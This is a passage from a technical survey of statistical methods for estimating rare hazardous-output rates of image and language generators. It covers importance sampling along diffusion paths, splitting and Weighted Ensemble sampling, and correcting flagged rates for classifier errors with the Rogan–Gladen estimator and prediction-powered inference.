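An evaluator might respond by sampling more widely, for example by raising the standard deviation of every coordinate from 1 to 1.2. For a single coordinate, this reduces the effective sample size by only about 5 percent. But the weights multiply across coordinates, as they did across Owen's tasks. With 100 coordinates, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 130, and with 512 it falls by a factor of about 80 billion. Discarding the harmless samples doesn't help much, since most coordinates vary just as widely among the hazardous ones.

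High dimension is not a problem if the hazard depends on one known direction, though finding that direction is difficult. Once it is known, the evaluator can shift the noise only along that direction, and the figure of 540 samples still holds if the boundary of the hazardous region is flat.

The cross-entropy method searches for a proposal automatically. It draws a batch of samples, keeps those closest to the rare event, fits a new proposal to them and repeats. Uribe and colleagues report that its use has been limited to around a hundred dimensions, because in higher dimensions fitting the proposal takes too many samples and the weights deteriorate. They extend the method by looking for the few directions on which failure depends. Physical models often have such directions because they smooth out small variations in their inputs.

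*A direct importance sampling-based framework for rare event uncertainty quantification* (Eshra, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht, 2024) handles several hundred random variables differently. It samples from a smoothed version of the ideal proposal whose normalising constant, the number that makes its probabilities add up to one, is unknown, and then estimates that constant with a second round of importance sampling. Both methods follow gradients of a function that measures how close the system is to failing. A yes-or-no hazard label has no such gradient, so an evaluator would need a hazard classifier with a smooth score.

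Automatic searches also tend to settle on one hazard and miss the others. Owen shows this with two independent normal coordinates. The cross-entropy method works when the rare event requires both to exceed 6, because there is only one region to find. If only one of them needs to exceed 6, there are two main regions, and the proposal moves towards one of them, so the estimate is about half the true probability. Unsafe images probably lie in far more than two regions of a GAN's noise space, since nudity and gore, for example, have little in common visually.

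Working in noise space may make this problem less severe. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) tested a normalizing flow, a generator whose output density can be computed because its network is invertible. They found that searching the noise was more efficient than placing the proposal directly on the outputs, and covered separate failures better. Their tests simulated a mobile robot, a racing car and a fighter jet avoiding the ground. However, the search started from a set of known or specified failures, so it offers little protection against kinds of failure nobody has listed.

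### Putting the weights on the denoising path

A diffusion model uses new noise at every step, so it has far more random inputs than a GAN. A single shift chosen in advance is unlikely to work for all of them, but the evaluator can choose the shift at each step after seeing the partly denoised image.

Let x_K be the initial noise, x₀ the finished image, and P(x_{k−1} | x_k) the model's probability density for moving from one image to the next. Let Q be the density for the same step when the evaluator steers it. The weight of a path is the product of the ratios P/Q over all its steps. The evaluator averages this weight over all the steered paths, counting it as zero for paths that end in a harmless image. This average estimates π without using the density of the finished image, which cannot be computed.

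Subedi and colleagues turn this idea into an estimator called DireSMC. It applies to events in which a measurable quantity φ(x), such as a regional temperature, reaches a threshold τ. A yes-or-no event gives no indication of which way to steer the sampling, so they replace it with a reward that rises smoothly as φ(x) approaches and passes τ. At each step, the model predicts the finished output from the current noisy one, and the reward r_k(x_k) reflects how likely that output is to reach the threshold. These predictions are poor when the current output is mostly noise, so the guidance starts at zero and increases gradually.

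To raise the reward, the guided step shifts the mean of the model's normal distribution by c_k times the reward's gradient ∇r_k. It leaves the variance v_k unchanged.

#### How the intractable densities cancel

DireSMC also compares unfinished images with one another, so that it can drop unpromising ones. The general formula for doing this multiplies each image's weight at every step by

[e^{r_{k−1}(x_{k−1})} / e^{r_k(x_k)}] × [p_{k−1}(x_{k−1}) / p_k(x_k)] × [F(x_k | x_{k−1}) / Q(x_{k−1} | x_k)].

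Here p_k is the density of images at noise level k, which nobody can compute. F is a distribution for going backwards, from the cleaner image to the noisier one, and the user is free to choose it. Subedi and colleagues choose the exact reverse of the model's own step, which Bayes' rule gives as

F(x_k | x_{k−1}) = p_k(x_k) × P(x_{k−1} | x_k) / p_{k−1}(x_{k−1}).

Substituting this into the formula cancels both intractable densities and leaves

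e^{r_{k−1}(x_{k−1}) − r_k(x_k)} × P(x_{k−1} | x_k) / Q(x_{k−1} | x_k).

P and Q are normal distributions with the same variance and different centres, so their ratio is simple. If ε is the random noise drawn at this step and ζ = c_k/√v_k, then

log(P/Q) = −(ζ²/2) × |∇r_k|² − ζ × (∇r_k · ε).

If the guidance pushes the image by one standard deviation and the random noise has no component in that direction, the ratio is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If the noise adds another standard deviation in the same direction, the ratio falls to 0.22, because the unguided model would rarely move the image that far. The sampler has already computed both ∇r_k and ε, so the weights require no extra runs of the network.

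#### Resampling and the final estimate

The weights become more unequal over successive steps. When the effective sample size falls below a chosen fraction of the number of images (half in one of the tests), DireSMC resamples. It copies images with large weights, discards many with small ones, and gives every remaining image the average weight. Small random moves then make the copies differ from one another. Resampling resembles splitting, except that splitting does not steer the runs.

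At the end, the method multiplies each finished image's weight by e^(−r₀) to remove the effect of the reward. It then averages the results over all the images, counting an image that misses the threshold as zero. Without resampling, the rewards cancel along the path, so the result is the same as averaging the product of the P/Q ratios, again counting misses as zero.

Estimating a probability requires keeping the average weight. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) also compares guided and unguided normal steps, for diffusion models that generate a robot's actions. It normalises the weights within each batch and makes them equal after resampling. The normalised weights are enough for choosing among samples, but on their own they no longer contain the scale needed to compute a rate.

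#### Unbiasedness and variance

Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any reward and any number of images or steps, so bad steering doesn't change the average result. The proof assumes that the guided steps can reach everything the unguided steps can, and that the random moves after resampling leave the intended distribution unchanged. The moves they use meet the second condition only approximately.

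The estimate is unbiased for the hazard rate of the sampler as run, including its number of steps. It is therefore also unbiased for a deployed generator's hazard rate if the product uses the same sampler. A different sampler could have a different rate, since Subedi and colleagues found that errors from using too few steps grew as the event became rarer. The simple weight formula works for basic stochastic samplers but not for deterministic ones or some more elaborate stochastic ones.

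A second theorem bounds the variance when there is no resampling. The bound depends on how closely the smooth reward matches the event and how closely the guided paths resemble the ideal ones, which are the paths the model itself takes when it produces the event. The variance is the same as for counting if there is no guidance and the reward is an exact yes or no. It can be small however rare the event is if the guidance is nearly ideal.

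Rarity therefore doesn't appear as a separate obstacle, although it may be harder to steer well towards a rarer event. An unbiased estimator can still miss a kind of hazard. If the guidance always leads to A, nearly every run will miss B, as in the earlier example.

### Tests on a mixture of normals and a climate model

Subedi and colleagues first tested DireSMC on a two-dimensional mixture of seven normal distributions, where they could calculate the true probabilities. The event was the first coordinate exceeding a threshold, and its probability ranged from 6.9 × 10⁻³ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 samples per run, the relative error stayed about the same across this range.

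They also compared it with a method by Manshausen and colleagues, which steers a deterministic version of the diffusion process and computes the density of each output. That method needed 3.5 times as many runs of the network per sample and gave more variable estimates. It also can't use resampling.

The second test used a diffusion model trained to imitate a climate simulator. The event was an unusually hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest, the region of the 2021 heatwave. The researchers repeated the run 16 times, each time with 1,024 samples and 200 denoising steps. They obtained reference rates by counting events in about 10 million ordinary samples.

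| Reference rate | Average estimate ÷ reference | Relative error of one run | Speed-up over counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The speed-ups account for the extra computation that guidance requires. The table implies that each guided sample took about as much computation as seven or eight ordinary ones. The advantage grows as the outputs get rarer, mainly because counting becomes so inefficient.

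At the lowest rate, ten million samples would contain only about 139 events, which gives the reference a relative error of about 8.5 percent. The 4 percent disagreement is well within that error, so this test can't reveal a small bias in DireSMC. It does rule out a large one, such as missing half the probability.

These conditions favour steering. Temperature and humidity vary smoothly, and the events are defined by thresholds on their regional averages. An average is a linear function of the output, so the look-ahead reward has a simple approximate formula. The researchers also knew in advance to steer toward hotter, drier outputs.

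### Unsafe images

No published work appears to use noise-space or path weights to estimate how often an image generator produces unsafe images, although a brief literature search could have missed some. In principle, an evaluator could use a hazard classifier's score as φ and steer a diffusion model towards high scores. The estimate would still be unbiased for the rate at which outputs exceed a chosen score, but its variance could be very large.

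One reason is that a neural network's score is not a linear function of the image, so the look-ahead formula would be less accurate. Another is that following the gradient of an image classifier can produce odd patterns that raise the score without showing anything hazardous. The importance weights would give such images the correct share of the estimate, which is probably tiny, but the evaluator would have used most of the computation on them. Finally, a single score covering nudity, gore and other hazards might steer nearly every path towards whichever is easiest to reach. Separate runs for each category would help, but only for categories the evaluator knows about.

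An evaluator could partly check such an estimator on a hazard common enough to count directly. A large disagreement between the estimate and the count would show that the method fails, though agreement at a rate of one in a thousand would not prove that it works at one in a million.

Recent studies of unsafe images count flagged outputs instead. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which tests whether a larger share of unsafe training images makes a model's outputs less safe, defines the unsafe generation rate as the average of a judge's yes-or-no flags. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) generates several images per prompt and counts an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flags it. It reports both the share of flagged images and the share of prompts with at least one flagged image. A path-weighted version of either study would need a graded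 score, rather than a yes-or-no flag, to steer the sampling.

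## Splitting promising partial outputs

Splitting spends more computation on runs that seem to be heading towards a hazard. It leaves the generator's probabilities alone, unlike importance sampling, which changes how the generator samples and corrects for the change afterwards. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin trace the method to Kahn and Harris, who in 1951 applied it to particles passing through shields. Whenever a simulated particle entered a more important region, such as a deeper layer of the shield, they replaced it with two copies. Each copy counted half as much as the original and then moved independently.

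### A product of likelier events

Suppose a progress score rises as a run gets closer to producing a hazard. Choose a series of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, where reaching L_K means that the hazard has occurred. A run can't reach a level without passing the ones below it, so

π = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach L_K, given L_{K−1}).

A hazard rate of one in a million could be the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. The evaluator then replaces each of those with ten copies, which brings the number back to 1,000, and about 100 of these copies reach the second level. After six stages, the evaluator multiplies the six observed fractions to estimate the hazard rate.

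If the runs at each stage were independent, the relative variance of each fraction would be 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The relative variance of the product would then be 1.009⁶ − 1 ≈ 0.055, giving a relative error of about 23 percent from 6,000 runs. Counting would need about 18 million runs to reach the same error.

The number of stages matters little as long as passing each one is not a rare event. Dividing the 6,000 runs among 20 stages, each with a probability of one half, gives an error of 26 percent, while dividing them between two stages, each with a probability of one in a thousand, gives 88 percent.

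In practice, the runs are not independent, because copies of the same run share its history and so have similar chances of reaching the next stage. The design effect for repeated prompts therefore applies too. If the correlation between ten copies of the same run were 0.2 at each stage, the error would rise from 23 to roughly 38 percent.

Dean and Dupuis describe two ways splitting can go wrong. If runs split too readily, the number of copies can grow exponentially. If too few runs reach the hazard, or their weights vary widely, the estimate has high variance. They note that the second problem is limited because no splitting weight can exceed one, whereas an importance sampling weight can be arbitrarily large.

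### Restarting a run

Splitting does not require the output density, but the evaluator must be able to save an unfinished run and continue it several times. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to simulated communication networks, stores everything needed to resume the simulation each time a run reaches a new level. It is enough to save the prompt and the text so far for a language model, or the partly denoised image and the step number for a diffusion model. Agents are harder because the evaluator must also restore their files and tools, and cannot return a real website, or a person who has already replied, to an earlier state.

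The copies also need fresh randomness, or they will all do the same thing. Splitting therefore doesn't help with a language model that always picks the most probable token. *GANISP* (Hassanaly, Glaws and King, 2021) studies this problem in deterministic physical simulations, where the usual remedy is to disturb each copy slightly. Random disturbances reduced the variance of the estimates for one system but not for another, whose states had smooth spatial patterns that the disturbances did not match. Training a GAN to produce more realistic disturbances reduced the variance there too, although the estimates were still biased at very small probabilities.

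### Splitting without partial outputs

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that a small random change to an image will make a classifier mislabel it. The method copies complete inputs, because an image classifier processes its whole input at once and has no partial run to copy. The progress score is the classifier's output for the most likely wrong label minus its output for the right one. This score rises gradually and reaches zero when the classifier fails.

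They used adaptive multilevel splitting, which chooses the levels as it goes. In most tests, they drew 10,000 changed images and set the first level so that the top tenth passed. They copied those images until there were 10,000 again, then made many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that took it back below the level. They repeated these steps until the level reached zero.

One test used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that, of 500 safety properties of this network, 172 could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and estimated zero for the rest. Counting with ten billion samples missed 8 of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with counting wherever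 counting was feasible.

The estimate is unbiased only if the random changes spread the copies properly over all the inputs above each level. Webb and colleagues found some bias when they kept more than a tenth of the inputs at each stage. Images with more pixels also required more random changes.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop, because the score never reaches zero if failure is impossible. It stops and returns an estimate of zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen floor. In one experiment, this floor was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is too small to check by counting failures.

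### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues adapted splitting to language models using the Weighted Ensemble method, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. The evaluator fixes a prompt and keeps N unfinished responses, called walkers, each with a starting weight of 1/N.

Checkpoints divide the response into segments. In the propagation step, the original model extends every walker to the next checkpoint, and each walker keeps its weight. In the binning step, the evaluator groups walkers that seem to have similar chances of ending in a hazard. In the resampling step, each bin receives a new number of walkers, usually about the same for every bin. The new walkers are random copies of those already in the bin, chosen in proportion to their weights, and they share the bin's total weight equally.

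Suppose there are eight walkers with weight 1/8 each, and seven look harmless while one looks promising. If the harmless and promising bins are each to hold four walkers, the harmless bin keeps four with weight 7/32 each, and the promising walker becomes four copies with weight 1/32 each. The model then continues all eight.

After the last segment, the estimate is the total weight of the hazardous responses:

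estimated π = Σ wᵢh(xᵢ), over all N walkers.

#### Why any binning is unbiased

Let ψ(x) be the probability that an unfinished response x will end in a hazard if the original model continues it. Nobody knows ψ, but the proof needs only the weighted total

S = Σ wᵢψ(xᵢ).

Every walker starts empty, with ψ equal to π, so S starts at π. Propagation leaves S unchanged on average, because the chance of a hazard from a prefix is the average of the chances from its possible continuations.

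Resampling also leaves S unchanged on average. In the example, the promising walker contributed ψ/8 before it was copied, and its four copies together contribute 4 × ψ/32 = ψ/8. In the harmless bin, resampling may drop a walker that would have become hazardous, but it may also copy that walker more than once.

When the responses are finished, ψ is 1 for hazardous responses and 0 for the others, so S is the estimate itself. The average of S is therefore π for any number of walkers and any binning rule that doesn't use information from the future, as long as every occupied bin keeps at least one walker.

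A poor progress score therefore causes variance rather than bias. For a bin with total weight W and n new walkers, resampling adds a variance of

W²V/n,

where V is the variance of ψ within the bin. If all the walkers in a bin have the same chance of becoming hazardous, it doesn't matter which ones survive. If a bin mixes one promising walker with many hopeless ones, the estimate depends heavily on whether the promising one happens to survive. The score doesn't have to predict ψ accurately, as long as it separates prefixes with different prospects.

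### Efficiency on toxic stories and harmful requests

The hazard classifier's score for the unfinished text can serve as a progress score, but it measures how harmful the text is already, which may reveal little after only a few words. Liu and colleagues therefore also used a standard clustering algorithm to group walkers by the model's internal activations. Their hybrid version uses activations early and switches to the classifier's score at a later checkpoint.

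They first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often its stories turned toxic. The task came from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which trains a function to guide unfinished text towards a chosen kind of ending. The reference rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for one prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. Each method used 14,336 samples per run, and the results cover 40 runs. An efficiency of 2 means counting would need twice as many samples to reach the same precision.

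| Progress signal | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Efficiency relative to counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 activations, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final-layer activations, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
| Layer 3 activations, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
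| Random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

The best version would need about 3.7 million samples to reach a relative error of 10 percent, compared with 8.1 million for counting, which is a modest gain. An evaluator would also have to choose the layer in advance, and a poor choice could remove the advantage.

A single run can be misleading. About 97 percent of the score-only version's finished stories were toxic, yet it was less efficient than counting, probably because most of those stories descended from a few early walkers and so were far from independent. To measure the error of a splitting estimate, the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times and see how much the results vary.

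Liu and colleagues report that their two best versions came within 1 to 4 percent of the reference rate, compared with 10.5 percent for Twisted SMC, the method from the 2024 paper, and 34.7 percent for Angell and colleagues' estimator. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, which gives it a relative error of about 28 percent, and the averages over 40 runs are similarly uncertain. The standard deviations are more informative. They were 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ for Twisted SMC and 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ for Angell and colleagues' estimator, against about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for counting with the same number of samples, so both would have done worse than counting on this prompt.

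The second test used harmful requests to two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,024 samples per run. For Llama, the hybrid version came closer to the reference rate than the other methods in the three categories that the main results cover:

| Category | Reference rate | Hybrid estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Expected standard deviation of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
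| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52% | 0.50% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76% | 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07% | 0.16% |

The last column follows from the binomial formula. Splitting seems to have helped only in the rarest category, and five runs per method are too few to be sure even of that. These rates are all too high to show how the method would perform on a large model at a rate of one in a million.

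### Changing the definition of a hazard

An evaluator can reuse Weighted Ensemble samples after revising the definition of a hazard, because the weights of all the finished responses add up to one and represent the original model's whole output distribution. The evaluator relabels the responses and adds up the weights of those that meet the new definition. The estimate is still unbiased, provided the new definition wasn't chosen by looking at those samples.

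Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold in steps, which raised the reference rate for another story prompt from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The hybrid versions reused the original samples and came within about 2 percent of the new rate. Twisted SMC and the estimator from Angell and colleagues gave less than half the new rate because their samples were concentrated on the most toxic stories.

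This was a fairly easy test, since the newly included stories were milder examples of the same hazard. If the new definition had added something unrelated to toxicity, such as private information, the bins would not have increased how often it was sampled. The estimate would still have been unbiased, but it might have been less precise than one from counting.

### When only text can be resubmitted

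The most efficient versions of splitting need the model's activations, which companies rarely provide. An outsider can still use splitting if the interface accepts an unfinished response and continues it. They can define the bins using the classifier's score or a separate model that groups similar texts. Both choices keep the estimate unbiased, but the score-only results for toxic stories suggest that splitting without activations could be worse than counting.

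The interface must also continue the response with the same probabilities as the original run. If it treats the resubmitted text as a new message, or divides it into different tokens, those probabilities change and the proof no longer applies. Hidden reasoning is a further problem, because the evaluator would need to restore it along with the visible text.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a different method for models whose internals are unavailable. The method represents the event as a region in a space of numerical vectors and reaches that region through larger ones where the behaviour is less severe. As in Webb and colleagues' method, the intermediate events are defined on complete trials, so this kind of splitting doesn't require restarting an unfinished response.

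### Splitting in activation space

Rare inputs to a language model are difficult to split because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Replacing one word may turn an output that is far from hazardous into a hazardous one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* avoids this problem by changing the model's activations instead of its input. Its method, GA-AMLS, estimates how often random inputs make a particular token the model's most likely output, the setting that Wu and Hilton introduced.

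GA-AMLS first records activations near the model's output for ordinary inputs and fits a heavy-tailed distribution to them. It then applies adaptive multilevel splitting to samples from this distribution. The progress score is the target token's output value minus the highest value for any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. Between levels, the method separates copied samples with small random moves guided by the gradient of the fitted distribution, which keeps the activations fairly typical.

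The tests covered 256 rare target tokens, eight input distributions, and models with one, two and four layers. Two methods that use importance sampling on the inputs often found no examples and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), an earlier method that recombines parts of recorded activations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. GA-AMLS had less bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token.

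#### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

Which method is better depends on the cost of each type of error. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate p is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that an evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice, so the adjusted scores may not reflect how the methods would perform.

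The paper proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate and so avoided the largest penalties. A safety evaluator might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason, but consistently high estimates are less useful for deciding whether a rate is acceptable.

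GA-AMLS also lacks the guarantee that Weighted Ensemble sampling has, because it samples from a fitted distribution rather than from the model's real activations, so a poor fit biases the estimate. The paper attributes some severe underestimates to this. The sampler may also find activations that no text could produce. So far, the evidence comes only from very small models, inputs made of independent random tokens, and single-token events, which are very different from harmful answers to realistic prompts.

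### Hazards with no visible build-up

Splitting works well when a hazard develops gradually, as when a story becomes steadily more violent, but it is much less useful when the output looks ordinary until the end. If every unfinished response has the same one-in-a-million chance of turning harmful in its final sentence, no prefix is a better candidate for copying than any other, and even perfect knowledge of the model's activations would not help.

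Splitting can be worse than counting in this situation. If a score unrelated to the hazard puts half the walkers in a bin with a tenth of the total weight, the unequal weights alone increase the number of samples needed by about 64 percent. Importance sampling could still help, but only if the evaluator knew which final sentence to favour and had the token probabilities.

The score can also miss a hazard that builds up gradually. An agent might gather passwords through individually harmless steps before misusing them, and a classifier that looks for openly harmful text would give those steps a low score. The model's activations might contain an earlier sign. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that activations can predict unsafe responses early, but this has to be checked for each kind of hazard.

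A single score may also favour one hazard over another, as it can when steering an image generator. With a toxicity score, little of the computation would go to a calm, technical explanation of how to make a poison, so most runs could miss it and give too low an estimate of the rate.

Webb and colleagues' stopping rule has a related problem, because the program can return zero when the score stops rising, even if the hazard is possible. This result looks the same as the zero returned when the hazard is impossible.

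An evaluator can test a progress score by taking prefixes from different bins, continuing each one many times and comparing how often each bin's continuations are hazardous. This works only if the hazard is common enough to appear in those continuations. For a very rare hazard, the evaluator would have to use a milder version, which may build up gradually even if the severe version does not.

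## Correcting the rate for the hazard classifier's mistakes

The calculations so far for counting, importance sampling and splitting have assumed that the labels are right. With an imperfect hazard classifier, these methods estimate how often the classifier flags an output, which can be very different from how often an output is hazardous. Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some patients and flag some healthy people. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct estimates of disease prevalence for these errors, and researchers now apply it to language-model judges.

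### From the flagged rate to the hazard rate

Let s be the classifier's sensitivity, the share of hazardous outputs it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. Every flagged output is either a real hazard or a false alarm, so the flagged rate r is

r = sπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (r − f)/(s − f).

The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator scales up the result to account for missed hazards. The difference s − f, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags hazardous and harmless outputs at the same rate. Many papers write it as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is 1 − f.

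Missed hazards lower the flagged rate and false alarms raise it. The two effects cancel when the true rate π equals f/(f + 1 − s), where s is the classifier's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. The flagged rate is too high when π is below this value and too low when π is above it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in add-on packages for AI agents, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 82.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 5.8 percent. For that classifier, the errors cancel at a true rate of about 25 percent. The flagged rate was close to this, at 26.1 percent, so the correction only raised the estimate to 26.5 percent. If 1 percent of packages had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged 6.6 percent.

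Corrections can be much larger for less common events. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of 2,977 British police incident logs. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0 percent (interval 3.7 to 6.5 percent).

### A hazard rate of one in 10,000

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. The table shows what happens as hazards become rarer:

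| True hazard rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real | Flagged rate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.09% | 99% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.999% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.190% | 47% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.109% | 8% | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 0.100% | 0.09% | 1,000 |

At a rate of one in 10,000, a million outputs contain 100 hazards. The classifier flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless outputs. For much rarer hazards, the flagged rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate and provides very little information about π. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains that false positives matter more than misses here because low sensitivity changes the relative error by a fixed amount, while false positives contribute f/π, which grows without limit as π shrinks.

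The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the rate of one in 10,000 exactly if the evaluator knows s and f. In practice, both have to come from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that people and the classifier have both labelled. If the classifier flags 10 of 10,000 harmless outputs, the 95 percent binomial interval for f runs from about 4.8 to 18.4 per 10,000. Putting the two ends of that interval into the formula gives

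(0.00109 − 0.00048)/(0.9 − 0.00048) ≈ 0.0007,

(0.00109 − 0.00184)/(0.9 − 0.00184) ≈ −0.0008.

The corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to seven times the true value. Running the classifier on more outputs does not help, because the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. People would have to label about 12 million harmless outputs to reduce the relative error to 10 percent. They could get the same precision without a classifier by labelling a million random outputs and counting the hazards.

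Uncertainty about the sensitivity affects the corrected rate much less. If the classifier catches 90 of 100 known hazards, the interval for s is about 82 to 95 percent, and the corrected rate varies only between 0.95 and 1.09 per 10,000. However, the known hazards must resemble the ones the generator produces for this estimate of s to be accurate. An evaluator who collects them by reviewing flagged outputs will leave out the kinds that the classifier misses and overestimate s.

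The false-positive rate also has to stay the same between calibration and use. If it rose from 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000 because users started asking more medical questions, the corrected hazard rate would roughly double.

Importance sampling and splitting can estimate the flagged rate from fewer outputs, but most flags are still false alarms, and a search guided by the classifier's score may favor outputs that the classifier mislabels. When the sampled outputs have unequal weights, the classifier's error rates need the same weighting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* therefore recommends drawing the human-checked outputs by the same random procedure as the main sample and applying the same weights.

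#### Negative estimates and silent judges

Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting GPT-5.4's judgments of whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 calibration pairs, so any flagged rate below 3.2 percent gives a corrected estimate of zero. The exact interval for that false-positive rate is about 0.7 to 9 percent. The study accounts for this uncertainty by resampling both error rates when calculating its intervals.

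For a rare hazard, a corrected estimate of zero or below is weak evidence of safety. In the example with a true rate of one in 10,000, about 42 percent of calibration sets with 10,000 harmless outputs would give a negative estimate. An evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on π without knowing f, because sπ cannot exceed r. The bound is r/s, which is 0.121 percent here.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in one set of conversations with transaction-handling agents. Without any flags, the correction could not recover the true rate. The paper also concludes that any nonzero rate from a judge with low sensitivity is too low, but this is true only if false alarms are rare. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, the flagged rate exceeds the true rate for any hazard rarer than about one in 800.

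The same paper warns against combining error rates measured in different units. The judge's sensitivity of about 0.2 is the share of failure patterns it detected, but the formula requires the share of failing conversational turns it detected. The paper therefore presents its corrected rates, which are three to six times the flagged rates, only as rough illustrations.

### Human review of flagged and unflagged outputs

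An evaluator can remove the false alarms by having people check every flagged output. In the example, they would read about 1,090 flagged outputs per million and confirm 90 as hazardous. To confirm 100 hazards, enough for a relative error of about 10 percent, the classifier would need to label 1.1 million outputs and people would need to read about 1,200 of them, far fewer than if they labelled every output by hand.

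This only measures the hazards that the classifier catches. The other tenth are among the unflagged outputs, at a rate of about one per 100,000, and people can find them only by reading unflagged outputs. A two-stage audit therefore adds a random sample of these:

estimated π = (confirmed hazards among the flags)/N + (1 − r) × (hazards found in the unflagged sample)/m,

where N is the number of outputs the classifier labelled and m is the number of unflagged outputs that people read.

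Estimating the second term requires people to read many outputs. If they read 10,000 unflagged outputs and find no hazards, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the missed rate, which is three times the entire hazard rate. If they read 100,000, they would find one hazard on average and none about 37 percent of the time. Finding none would put the total rate between 9 and 12 per 100,000, ignoring the sampling error in the flags.

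To estimate how many hazards the classifier misses, reviewers can read more of the outputs that score just below its threshold and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. This is efficient if the missed hazards score close to the threshold. It doesn't help with hazards that the classifier confidently labels harmless, so some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores.

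### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It corrects the classifier's average error without estimating sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. People label m random outputs from the generator being tested. Let y be the human label for an output and ŷ the classifier's, with 1 meaning hazardous. The estimate is

estimated π = r − average of (ŷ − y) over the m outputs.

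Suppose people label a sample of 10,000 outputs and find one hazard, while the classifier flags 11. In this sample, the classifier overcounts by 10 per 10,000. If it flags 10.9 per 10,000 outputs overall, subtracting the overcount gives a corrected rate of 0.9 per 10,000. This estimate is right on average for any sample size, provided the labeled sample is random and the labels are correct.

A later version, PPI++, lets the evaluator choose how much to rely on the classifier:

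estimated π = average of y + λ × (r − flagged rate among the m outputs).

Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary count of the human labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original PPI. If the classifier has labelled far more outputs than people have, the best λ is the share of flagged outputs that are hazardous minus the share of unflagged outputs that are hazardous. In the rare example this is about 0.08, because 92 percent of the flags are false, so PPI++ gives the classifier's labels little weight.

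#### Comparing the estimators

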